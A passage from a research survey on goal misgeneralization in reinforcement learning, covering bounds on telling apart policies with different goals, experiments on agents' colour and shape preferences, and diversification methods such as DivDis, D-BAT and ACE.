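Agents in training rarely keep to their preferred route. Many learners take a random action every so often, so a down-first agent will sometimes end up in the upper row. These detours expose differences in how two policies act away from a shared route, but they don't necessarily reveal the goal.

The detours never lead to a level with the coin at L1. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training tasks can lead to it. Their example of an unreachable task is one with a new background color, because no action changes the background during an episode. No action moves the coin to a new position either. Exploration can take the agent to every square in the level with the coin at L5, but from each square the agent would make the same moves whether it was heading for the coin or the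 corner. Weltevrede and colleagues note that a policy can act correctly in every reachable state and still do arbitrarily badly on unreachable tasks.

Exploration can still change what the agent learns. In one Explore-Go experiment, an agent has to reach the center of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training tasks has its own background color and starting position. Along the optimal routes, each color always goes with the same correct move, so an agent could learn to act on color alone. Explore-Go starts each episode with a purely exploratory phase of random length and trains the agent only on what follows, so the agent sees every color paired with every correct move. Across 100 random seeds, agents trained this way generalized to a new background color, but agents trained with PPO alone did not.

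A later version of this work, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* by Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), tests the idea in a maze of four connected rooms. Adding some random moves to the learner's stored experience left its training performance almost unchanged and slightly improved its performance on new mazes, but made its estimates of future reward less accurate. Explore-Go generalized better still, and its estimates were more accurate.

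The method works on the cross because an agent can walk to another arm while the color stays the same, which breaks the link between color and move. In the 2-by-5 grid, no path the agent takes breaks the link between coin and corner. More exploration might by chance make training favor one of the two goals, but a measure limited to reachable states could not show which.

### Policies that almost match

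Two real networks seldom match exactly. In the same state, one might go right with probability 0.99999 and the other with probability 0.99998. The proof above does not apply to such a pair, but a similar argument limits how different their runs can look.

Suppose that in every state the policies visit, the total variation distance between their action probabilities is at most δ. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a 2015 paper on reinforcement learning, uses a technique called coupling that gives the bound. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) has both policies run side by side on the same random seed, with the draws arranged so that they pick different actions with probability at most δ in any state. As long as the policies have not yet disagreed, they are in the same state. The chance that they never disagree in T steps is therefore at least (1 − δ)ᵀ. Their trajectories can differ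 only if they disagree at some point, so

distance between T-step trajectories ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ Tδ

For several independent runs, Kontorovich gives the standard rule that the distance between two collections is at most the sum of the distances between their members. Hence

distance between n runs ≤ nTδ

With T = 100 steps, δ = 0.00001 and n = 100 runs, the bound is 0.1. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose one of the two policies, runs it 100 times and asks an observer which policy it was. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) discusses this kind of test. The observer's best possible success rate is ½ plus half the total variation distance, so it is at most 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the data-processing inequality, an observer who sees only a descriptor of the runs cannot do better.

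The true distance may be well below the bound, and how quickly it grows with the number of runs depends on how the policies differ. A rare action that only one policy takes is much easier to detect than a small difference in how often both policies take a common action, as two cases from Kontorovich's proofs illustrate. If one policy does something in 1% of its runs and the other never does it, the distance is 0.01 for a single run and 0.63 after 100 runs, when an ideal observer would be right 82% of the time. If the policies do it in 50.5% and 49.5% of their runs, the distance for a single run is also 0.01, but after 100 runs it is at most 0.1.

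*Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) proves a similar bound for the discounted time that policies spend in each state. If the action probabilities of two policies differ by at most α on average over the states one of them visits, the total variation distance between their discounted state visits is at most α/(1 − γ). With α = 0.00001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.001, the same as Tδ for one run of 100 steps. Because α is an average, the policies may act completely differently in some states, as long as they rarely visit those states.

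No number of runs can separate policies that behave identically in training, but enough runs might separate policies that behave almost identically. With 1,000 runs instead of 100, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules this out. Small differences in behavior during training could therefore, in principle, reveal a policy's goal. For example, a coin-seeker might hesitate slightly when an obstacle hides the coin, while a corner-seeker carries on.

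Diversity methods reward large differences between policies. For two policies whose action vectors are a distance d apart, DvD's diversity term is 1 − exp(−d²/l²). With l = 1, the term is 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 0.01, so a distance 100 times smaller makes the term over 6,000 times smaller. AutoQD's descriptor keeps only the directions of greatest variation. If the grid's routes are at least 0.4 apart and the goals cause a difference of 0.001, those directions will describe routes.

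The classifier in DIAYN and SMERL is more sensitive to small differences. Even so, if two equally likely skills visit states with distributions 0.001 apart, their average bonus per step is at most 0.001 × log 2 ≈ 0.0007. Two skills that never visit the same state can earn log 2 ≈ 0.69. The bonus for taking a new route is therefore about a thousand times larger than the bonus for preserving a slight difference in behavior that comes from a different goal.

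A researcher cannot tell from the training runs alone which small differences between policies are related to their goals, because even two coin-seekers will differ slightly if they are trained from different random seeds. Many more runs and a measure built to detect the faint traces of goals would not solve this problem.

### More training levels

If training omits the situations that would reveal a policy's goal, training on more varied levels may help, depending on what the new levels contain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. They call it distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a fixed amount C short of the best possible return for the intended goal.

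Suppose we add a thousand grids of different sizes to the training environment, each with the coin in the lower right corner. The new levels allow many new routes, which could fill many new cells in an archive. But every new level is non-distinguishing, and a coin-seeker and a corner-seeker that take the same route in each are still at distance zero. Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels that varied in this way.

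Moving the coin is not always enough either. If the agent starts at U1 with the coin at L3, a corner-seeker that goes down in column 1, 2 or 3 reaches the coin on its third move, which ends the episode. A down-first corner-seeker and a down-first coin-seeker therefore still behave identically. Only corner-seekers that go down in column 4 or 5 miss the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' full name for such a level is "possibly proxy-distinguishing", because it penalizes some ways of pursuing the proxy goal, but perhaps not the one a given policy has learned. The level that starts at L3 with the coin at L1 penalizes every corner-seeker, since they all walk away from the coin.

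Suppose a share α of the training levels is fully separating and the rest are non-distinguishing. A coin-seeker and a corner-seeker that match on the other levels produce trajectories exactly α apart. If α is one in a thousand, the five runs that AutoQD makes of each policy will include no separating level 99.5% of the time. Even 100 runs will include none about 90% of the time.

Such rare levels also do little to keep training from producing corner-seekers, like the mouse that heads for where the cheese usually is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a proxy-seeker loses at most 1 on each of them and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that may stop anywhere within ε of the optimum may stop at this policy. When a share β of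 the deployment levels is distinguishing, the same policy can fall more than βC short of the optimum. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy within 0.001 of the optimum in training can lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

Adding more distinguishing levels makes the goals easier to tell apart, but it also lowers the proxy-seeker's score. If a tenth of the levels are fully separating, a corner-seeker that collects no coins there loses about a tenth of the maximum return. SMERL with a tolerance of 1% would then give it no diversity bonus, and in MAP-Elites a coin-seeker that lands in the same cell would replace it. This helps a developer looking for a single good policy, but a search meant to list the possible goals would discard policies it needs to find.

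Suppose a search accepts only policies that score within ε of the optimum, and a proxy-seeker loses at least c on every distinguishing level. The proxy-seeker can qualify only if these levels make up at most ε/c of training. Its trajectories are then at most ε/c away from those of a coin-seeker that matches it on all other levels. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the distance is at most 0.02, while any two routes in the 2-by-5 grid are at least 0.4 apart. A stricter score requirement lowers this limit. The search can avoid the limit only by measuring differences on levels that do not count toward the score.

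## Experiments in which equally capable policies diverge outside training

The coin-seekers and corner-seekers in the 2-by-5 grid are hypothetical. Several groups have trained large numbers of real agents, checked that they could do the task, and then placed them in situations where different goals require different moves. The agents behaved differently from one another, although most fell into a few common patterns.

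### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested them in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. They seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it. This made the line disappear in about half of the levels, but the gem disappeared in only about a fifth. They therefore built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colors. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over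 1,000 agents.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, for 10 million steps each. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined both the network's initial weights and the training mazes, so the results don't separate the effects of the two. The researchers then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured capability by the average number of steps to reach an object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. They measured preference by the share of levels in which the agent touches one object before the other.

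An agent that touches one object first in 80% of levels counts as fully preferring it, because an agent heading for one object sometimes runs over the other on the way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, where an agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only the line should therefore touch it first in about 80% of levels, and one that pursues only the gem should touch the line first in about 20%. This baseline is approximate, and some agents trained on red lines later scored above 80%, perhaps because they treated the other object as a wall and steered around it.

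Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference but were just as capable. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents could no longer navigate well.

The proposed explanation is that the agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and may rely on different grids. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. In the green grid, a green line looks the same as a yellow line, so an agent that relies on this grid goes to the green line. In the red grid, the green line has a value of zero, so an agent that relies on this grid goes to the yellow gem.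 The first agent appears to seek lines and the second appears to seek yellow, but they may differ only in which grid they use.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds, where a yellow line shows up only in the red and green grids. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). This is good evidence that the color grids matter, but it leaves the rest of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned about shape as well.

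Another result does not fit the explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background to generalize in the same way, because the line appears only in the red grid. A yellow line looks identical to the red line in that grid. Yet when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half pursued the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

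### Rare goals and repeated training

The largest run used 512 agents trained to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color grids, which gives the agents more ways to solve the task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and looked for outliers. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Two others did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue grid. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, which is a loss of competence rather than a different goal.

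A search of 512 agents on 22 measurements will find some odd ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one agent whose preferences ran in a circle from cyan to yellow to purple and back, because each preference was close to 50%. A strong preference is harder to dismiss, since the standard error of a share measured over 1,000 levels is at most 1.6 percentage points. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 for the true rate.

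Repeated training can list common goals in few runs. If a fifth of seeds lead to some goal, ten runs will include it 89% of the time. Rare goals take many more runs. If a goal appears once in 500 seeds, 100 runs would miss it 82% of the time, and even 512 runs would miss it 36% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 1,500 runs, which is 1,000 hours of computing in the simplified maze and 60,000 in the original one. Nearly all of those runs would repeat preferences already on the list.

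Even this depends on the researcher testing the right pair of objects. If no level had contained both a white gem and a yellow line, the one-in-512 agent might have seemed ordinary.

### Training history

A developer can also vary what an agent learns before the final task. Brown and Young trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object that had one of three colors and one of four shapes. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination. They then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object, which was red or black, producing 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor object that gave no reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

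Brown and Young tested all 298 agents on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. One color and two shapes in the set were never part of a training goal. Each agent had learned to reach one particular object at a time, so its choices between two unfamiliar objects could easily have been erratic.

They were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

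P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a probability of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of cases. One number per object therefore predicts most of these agents' choices, so it is reasonable to write their goals as reward functions, although this does not show that the networks contain such numbers.

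The scores also reflect earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher on average than they did in comparable agents that never trained on them.

When two goals shared a feature, swapping the order in which an agent trained on them could change its final preferences considerably. An agent that trained on a red cross after a red diamond came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals had no feature in common.

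Brown and Young trained only one seed per pipeline (their term for a sequence of training stages), so the difference between any two of their agents may be partly luck. The color-versus-shape study suggests that luck can matter a great deal. Averages over many pipelines are more reliable, and Brown and Young argue that having many similar pipelines partly makes up for the missing seeds. But one seed per pipeline is not enough to measure how much the preferences from a single pipeline vary.

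Agents with swapped training orders finish training on different objects, so it is hard to treat them as two solutions to the same task. It is fairer to compare agents that share a final stage and differ only in their earlier training. Early goals persist, which shows that these agents can also have different preferences.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. Each object has a feature vector φ, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

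v = φ · Sw

where w holds the ten changing numbers. The matrix S is fixed. It sets how quickly each feature gains value, and how far training on one feature affects the others. The model says that an agent alone with an object reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

To simulate a training stage, the method adjusts w step by step to raise this probability for the goal object. It also adds a bonus for randomness, with weight τ, which keeps the probability below 1. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, and the result is

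w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

Here v_old is the goal's value at the start of the stage. Each stage starts with the w that the previous one produced, so old values persist unless the new goal changes them. The formula also accounts for the red cross that follows a red diamond. Red is already valuable, so v_old is already close to 1/τ and the cross shape gains little.

The fitted model uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents. For an agent trained only on a red cross, it assigns a value of 1.43 to the red cross, 0.73 to a black cross, −1.34 to a red ring and 0 to reaching nothing. In a maze with a black cross and a red ring, the model therefore predicts that the agent will reach the cross first in 62% of episodes, the ring first in 8% and neither in 30%.

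Brown and Young compared the method with simpler ones on pipelines they had left out of the fitting. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly:

| Prediction method | Error on left-out pipelines |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Latent policy gradients, last stage only | 0.207 |
| Latent policy gradients, no effect of one feature on another | 0.179 |
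| Latent policy gradients, order of stages ignored | 0.155 |
| Latent policy gradients, full version | 0.153 |

Leaving out the earlier stages raises the error by a third. Including their order reduces the error very little on average, but more when Brown and Young fit the model to single-stage agents and use it on two-stage ones (0.185 with order, 0.202 without). On the full data, the model picks the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

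Such a model could help list goals, because it can predict what thousands of untried training histories would produce using little compute. But it gives only one prediction per history, and repeated training on the same history from different seeds can produce several goals. It also needs preference data from similar agents, and it can only describe goals in terms of the features that Brown and Young supplied.

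### Shape or color?

Brown and Young found that shape usually guided their agents more than color did, which seems to contradict the original preference for yellow gems. In their fitted model, the strength of a feature (its diagonal entry in SSᵀ) is 8.9 for crosses and 6.1 for both rings and pluses. The colors are weaker, at 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, the color of the walls. Diamonds are an exception among the shapes at 3.5, and the agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things.

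They attribute the preference for shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. This bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents that preferred the yellow gem also used convolutional networks.

The way the mazes display objects may explain part of the difference. Brown and Young's objects each fill 16 × 16 pixels, while a visible object in the largest of the original mazes was one to four pixels, which leaves hardly any shape to learn. Yellow also overlaps with both red and green in the agent's input, while Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use a separate grid. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so neither study supports a general rule about whether agents prefer shape or color.

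### When separating situations become rare

In the experiments described so far, the goals fit the training task equally well. In other experiments, researchers include a controlled amount of evidence against the proxy goal in training.

Shah and colleagues built a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, which destroys the monster and is used up. Shields earn no points. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes.

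Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same behavior. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The 25-step agents still collected some apples, so their goal lay somewhere between the intended one and a pure preference for shields.

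Shah and colleagues trained ten seeds for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. This is a sensible way to compare episode lengths, but it hides any differences in goals between seeds.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues controlled the evidence more precisely by setting the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal. They tested shares of 0%, several values from 0.001% to 10%, and 100% in three gridworlds. In the first, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Training levels there mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

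The standard training method, domain randomization, draws every level from the fixed training distribution. Agents trained this way pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the levels in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. These agents still did well on ordinary levels and collected plenty of proxy reward on the distinguishing ones, so they were not simply incompetent. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. The share needed evidently depends on the task. It also depends on the amount of training, since much longer training made agents in the dish world slightly more robust.

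The alternative is to let an adversary choose levels on which the agent has high regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes the policy can observe everything relevant about the level.

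The experiments tested two approximations of this ideal. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also edits the stored levels to create similar ones. Both need to estimate regret. A practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return so far in the level. An idealized estimate replaces that highest return with the best possible return, found by solving the level exactly.

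In the corner world, every regret-based method avoided the proxy goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact solutions was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero. PLR⊥ with the practical estimate was the least robust overall. In the main experiments, no method could avoid the proxy goal when the share was zero, because ACCEL's edits could not create distinguishing levels. When the edits were changed so that they could create such levels, ACCEL avoided the proxy goal even at a share of zero.

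In the key world, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return on them by chance. The estimated regret therefore stays low even when the true regret is high, and the adversary neglects the levels that would have corrected the agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also took one policy from each training setup in the corner world and moved the cheese around a fixed maze. As distinguishing levels became more common in training, the policies found the cheese in more positions. Like the shield collectors, some policies fell between the intended goal and the proxy, so a list of goals for this task would depend on how finely one divides the range between the two.

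### Matched skill and matched behavior

These experiments show that similarly capable agents can pursue different things outside training, but none of the studies compared full trajectories, so the agents may have been distinguishable in training. Two maze agents can both average four steps per level and still take different routes. An agent that relies on the red grid might hesitate on reddish backgrounds, where the line is harder to see. A behavior descriptor might pick up some of these differences.

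Policies can diverge outside training even when they have the same goal. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that robot policies trained from different seeds learned different ways to put a peg in a hole. Some dropped the peg above the hole and grasped it again at a better angle, which worked in simulation but often failed on a real robot. All the policies were trying to insert the peg. How well a policy coped with random noise in its actions was a good guide to its real-world success, but this test measures robustness and could easily favor a policy that pursues a proxy goal very robustly.

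No published study appears to have run a quality-diversity search on a task like these and counted the goals in the resulting archive. *Exploring Novel Quality Diversity Methods For Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a fairly close method, applying MAP-Elites to agents that play several game levels and sorting them by which levels they can solve. Sorting agents this way worked poorly, and most of the search variants had trouble finding agents that solved more than one level. Even in a successful search, it could separate goals only if agents with different goals behaved differently on some of the levels.

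Armstrong and colleagues came closest to listing the possible goals, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE on CoinRun. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved the images without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. After further training on the coin reward function, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidates reached it in 65.42%.

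Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied this kind of diversification to reinforcement learning. SMERL is arguably an earlier example, but its policies differed in their paths rather than their goals. ACE produces different goals, but it needs images from outside the training environment to do so. Its two candidates for CoinRun also leave out other goals that fit the training data, such as heading for the wall at the end of the level.

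## Measuring diversity on held-out environments

A search can use the ordinary training levels to decide whether a policy is good enough, and a set of held-out levels, where policies receive no reward, to decide whether it differs from the policies already found. A proxy-seeker can head for its proxy on the held-out levels without lowering its score, so the search can tell it apart from a coin-seeker without rejecting it. Researchers first developed this idea for image classifiers, and nearly all the evidence about it still comes from image classification.

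### The near-optimal set

Suppose every waterbird in a set of training photos is on water and every landbird is on land. A classifier can label all the photos correctly by looking at the bird or by looking at the background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe this ambiguity with a near-optimal set:

F^ε = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε}

Here F contains every function the network could represent, L(f) is the average loss of f on the training distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. The bird classifier and the background classifier are both in this set, even when ε = 0. More photos from the same source would not separate them, just as more training runs cannot separate a coin-seeker and a corner-seeker that take the same route.

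The near-optimal set is far too large to explore directly. Lee and colleagues therefore add a collection D of unlabeled photos from the setting where they want to use the classifier. They treat two functions as the same if they agree on all of D:

f ~ g if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D

The bird classifier and the background classifier count as different only if D includes a waterbird on land. The choice of D therefore determines which differences the method can find.

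### DivDis

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, for "diversify and disambiguate". It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which is a separate classifier. At every step, the algorithm draws a batch of labeled training photos and a batch of unlabeled ones, and adjusts the network to reduce

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. L_xent is the usual classification loss on the labeled photos, so every head has to do well in training.

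L_MI is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the unlabeled photos. For two heads with answers a and b, it is

L_MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is how often the two answers occur together and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs separately. It is zero when knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's. A bird classifier and a background classifier reach this minimum if the unlabeled photos show each kind of bird equally often on each background.

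A head could also make the mutual information zero by giving the same answer for every unlabeled photo. The regularizer L_reg discourages this by penalizing a head when its mix of answers on the unlabeled photos differs from an expected mix, such as the mix of labels in training. On a simple two-dimensional problem, both heads first learned nearly the same function, then came to rely on different features.

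Someone still has to choose a head. In DivDis, a person labels the few unlabeled photos with the largest total difference between the heads' predictions, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. One label was enough on an artificial task that joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck. A person can also choose without new labels, by looking at which part of a training image each head relies on.

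Using several heads to pick the photos matters because a more common method, labeling the examples about which a single model is least certain, can fail. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this happens when a misleading feature has matched the label in training. The model is then confidently wrong about many of the examples that would correct it, so they don't get selected for labeling. A background classifier may confidently misclassify a waterbird on land, but a bird classifier will disagree with it, and that disagreement marks the photo as one to label.

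Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a set of composite photos in which bird and background match perfectly in training. They measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst of the four bird-background combinations. DivDis reached 82.4%, while two independently trained models reached 34.8%, or 36.0% with DivDis's selection step. Using labels to select the right hypothesis works only if one of the models has learned it, and neither of the independently trained models had.

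DivDis also needed few labels. With 4 labels, it beat two rival methods that used 128, both on Waterbirds-CC and on a similar task with celebrity photos. One added labeled photos of the missing combinations to ordinary training, and the other retrained the last layer of a finished network on a balanced set of labeled photos. Lee and colleagues also gave DivDis a large unlabeled set, so the comparison shows that it needed fewer labels, not that it needed less data overall.

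For someone who wants to list hypotheses rather than pick the best, a harder test is more informative. Each image in it combined a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle or other object, and all four parts predicted the label perfectly in training. Lee and colleagues recorded the best accuracy any head achieved on each part when the other parts no longer matched it:

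| Part of the image | Two heads | Four heads | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Object photo | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every part, but even with four, the search did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing on the object photo. The hypotheses that are hardest to learn are the most likely to be missed, even when there are as many heads as hypotheses.

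### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, published a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains one ordinary model, then a second that must fit the training data and disagree with the first on each unlabeled image. For two classes, the loss on an image is

−log(p₁⁽⁰⁾ p₂⁽¹⁾ + p₁⁽¹⁾ p₂⁽⁰⁾)

where p₁⁽⁰⁾ is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The bracket is the probability that the two models choose different classes if each chooses at random according to its own probabilities.

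DivDis and D-BAT reward different things. Suppose two models are always 90% sure of their answers, and each chooses the two classes equally often, both where they agree and where they disagree. The two losses are then:

| Share of unlabeled images on which the models agree | DivDis's mutual information | D-BAT's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 1.71 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.58 |
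| 0% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

DivDis favors models that agree half the time, as they would by chance, while D-BAT favors models that never agree. Lee and colleagues defend the DivDis approach by pointing out that a classifier and its exact opposite use the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information scores two opposite models as badly as two identical ones, even though the opposite models make different predictions.

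Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that D-BAT works in an ideal case where color and shape both predict the label perfectly in training and the first model relies on color alone. If the unlabeled data contain the combinations of color and shape missing from training, the best second model relies on shape alone. In an experiment with colored digits, when the colors were random, an ordinary model scored 12.3% and the better of the two D-BAT models scored 90.2%.

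D-BAT can work with unlabeled images from outside the setting where the model will be used. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained and tested it on the digits 0 to 4, with randomly colored digits from 5 to 9 as unlabeled data, it still reached 90.1% accuracy. But on the task that joins digits to cars and trucks, replacing the cars and trucks in the unlabeled images with other subjects, such as frogs and cats, lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%, compared with 50.0% for an ordinary model. A held-out level could similarly be useful even if it differs from deployment, though probably less so as the differences grow.

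### The spurious ratio

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show that the two losses suit different unlabeled data. They describe the data by the spurious ratio, the share of examples on which a spurious hypothesis h gives the same answer as the intended one, h*:

r = P(h(x) = h*(x))

The two hypotheses always agree when r = 1, as in training, and always disagree when r = 0. If r = 0.5 in a task with two balanced classes, the spurious answer gives no information about the intended one. For policies, the corresponding number is the share of held-out situations in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for the same behavior.

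In a two-dimensional problem, Benoit and colleagues prove that D-BAT's loss leads to the intended hypothesis when r = 0, and DivDis's when r = 0.5. At the other value of r, each loss leads to a wrong second hypothesis. At r = 0, DivDis's mutual-information loss favors a diagonal boundary that mixes the two features. At r = 0.5, D-BAT's loss favors the exact reverse of the first hypothesis, because that is the only way to disagree with it everywhere.

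Tests with digits joined to cars or trucks followed the same pattern. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points when the ratio moved away from each method's best value, and neither adjusting the weight on disagreement nor adding hypotheses recovered the loss. Both methods fell to chance as r approached 1, where the unlabeled images repeat the training correlation. Labeling those images by digit then gives the same answers as labeling them by vehicle.

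The original results on Waterbirds reflect DivDis's best case, a spurious ratio of 0.5, because half the birds of each kind in the evaluation photos are on each background. Few developers could count on this ratio with data they had not designed.

The choice of network matters too. With the unlabeled data fixed, moving from the best architecture and pretraining method to the second best lowered the score by up to 20 points, and the best choice differed between datasets. In one experiment by Benoit and colleagues, changing only the unlabeled images reversed which of two architectures worked with D-BAT. With one set of images, a simple multilayer network scored 89.2% and a ResNet18, a standard image network, scored 56.7%. With the other set, the multilayer network scored 55.4% and the ResNet18 scored 77.0%.

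Searching for more hypotheses did not close these gaps. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second-best network scored 57.1% with two, three, four or five hypotheses. DivDis's second-best stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and DivDis got worse with many more hypotheses, such as 64. A third and fourth head did help on the four-part images, but those images had four predictive features, and Waterbirds-CC has two obvious ones.

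More generally, extra hypotheses may not help because a flexible network can fit the training labels and still give any pattern of answers elsewhere. For 20 unlabeled images and two classes, there are 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of hypotheses can be very diverse without containing a useful one. With 20 images, for example, there can be 39 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half the images and none is right on more than half. Disagreement works in practice because networks learn some patterns much more easily than others, and the intended hypothesis is sometimes among the easier ones.

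### ACE

Armstrong and colleagues knew of these methods when they applied ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") to CoinRun. Their agent looked for several reward functions that fit the same experience, rather than starting with several policies. This makes the task similar to classifying photos. Frames in which the agent has just received a reward form one class, and all other frames form the other. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the right end of the level predict the class equally well.

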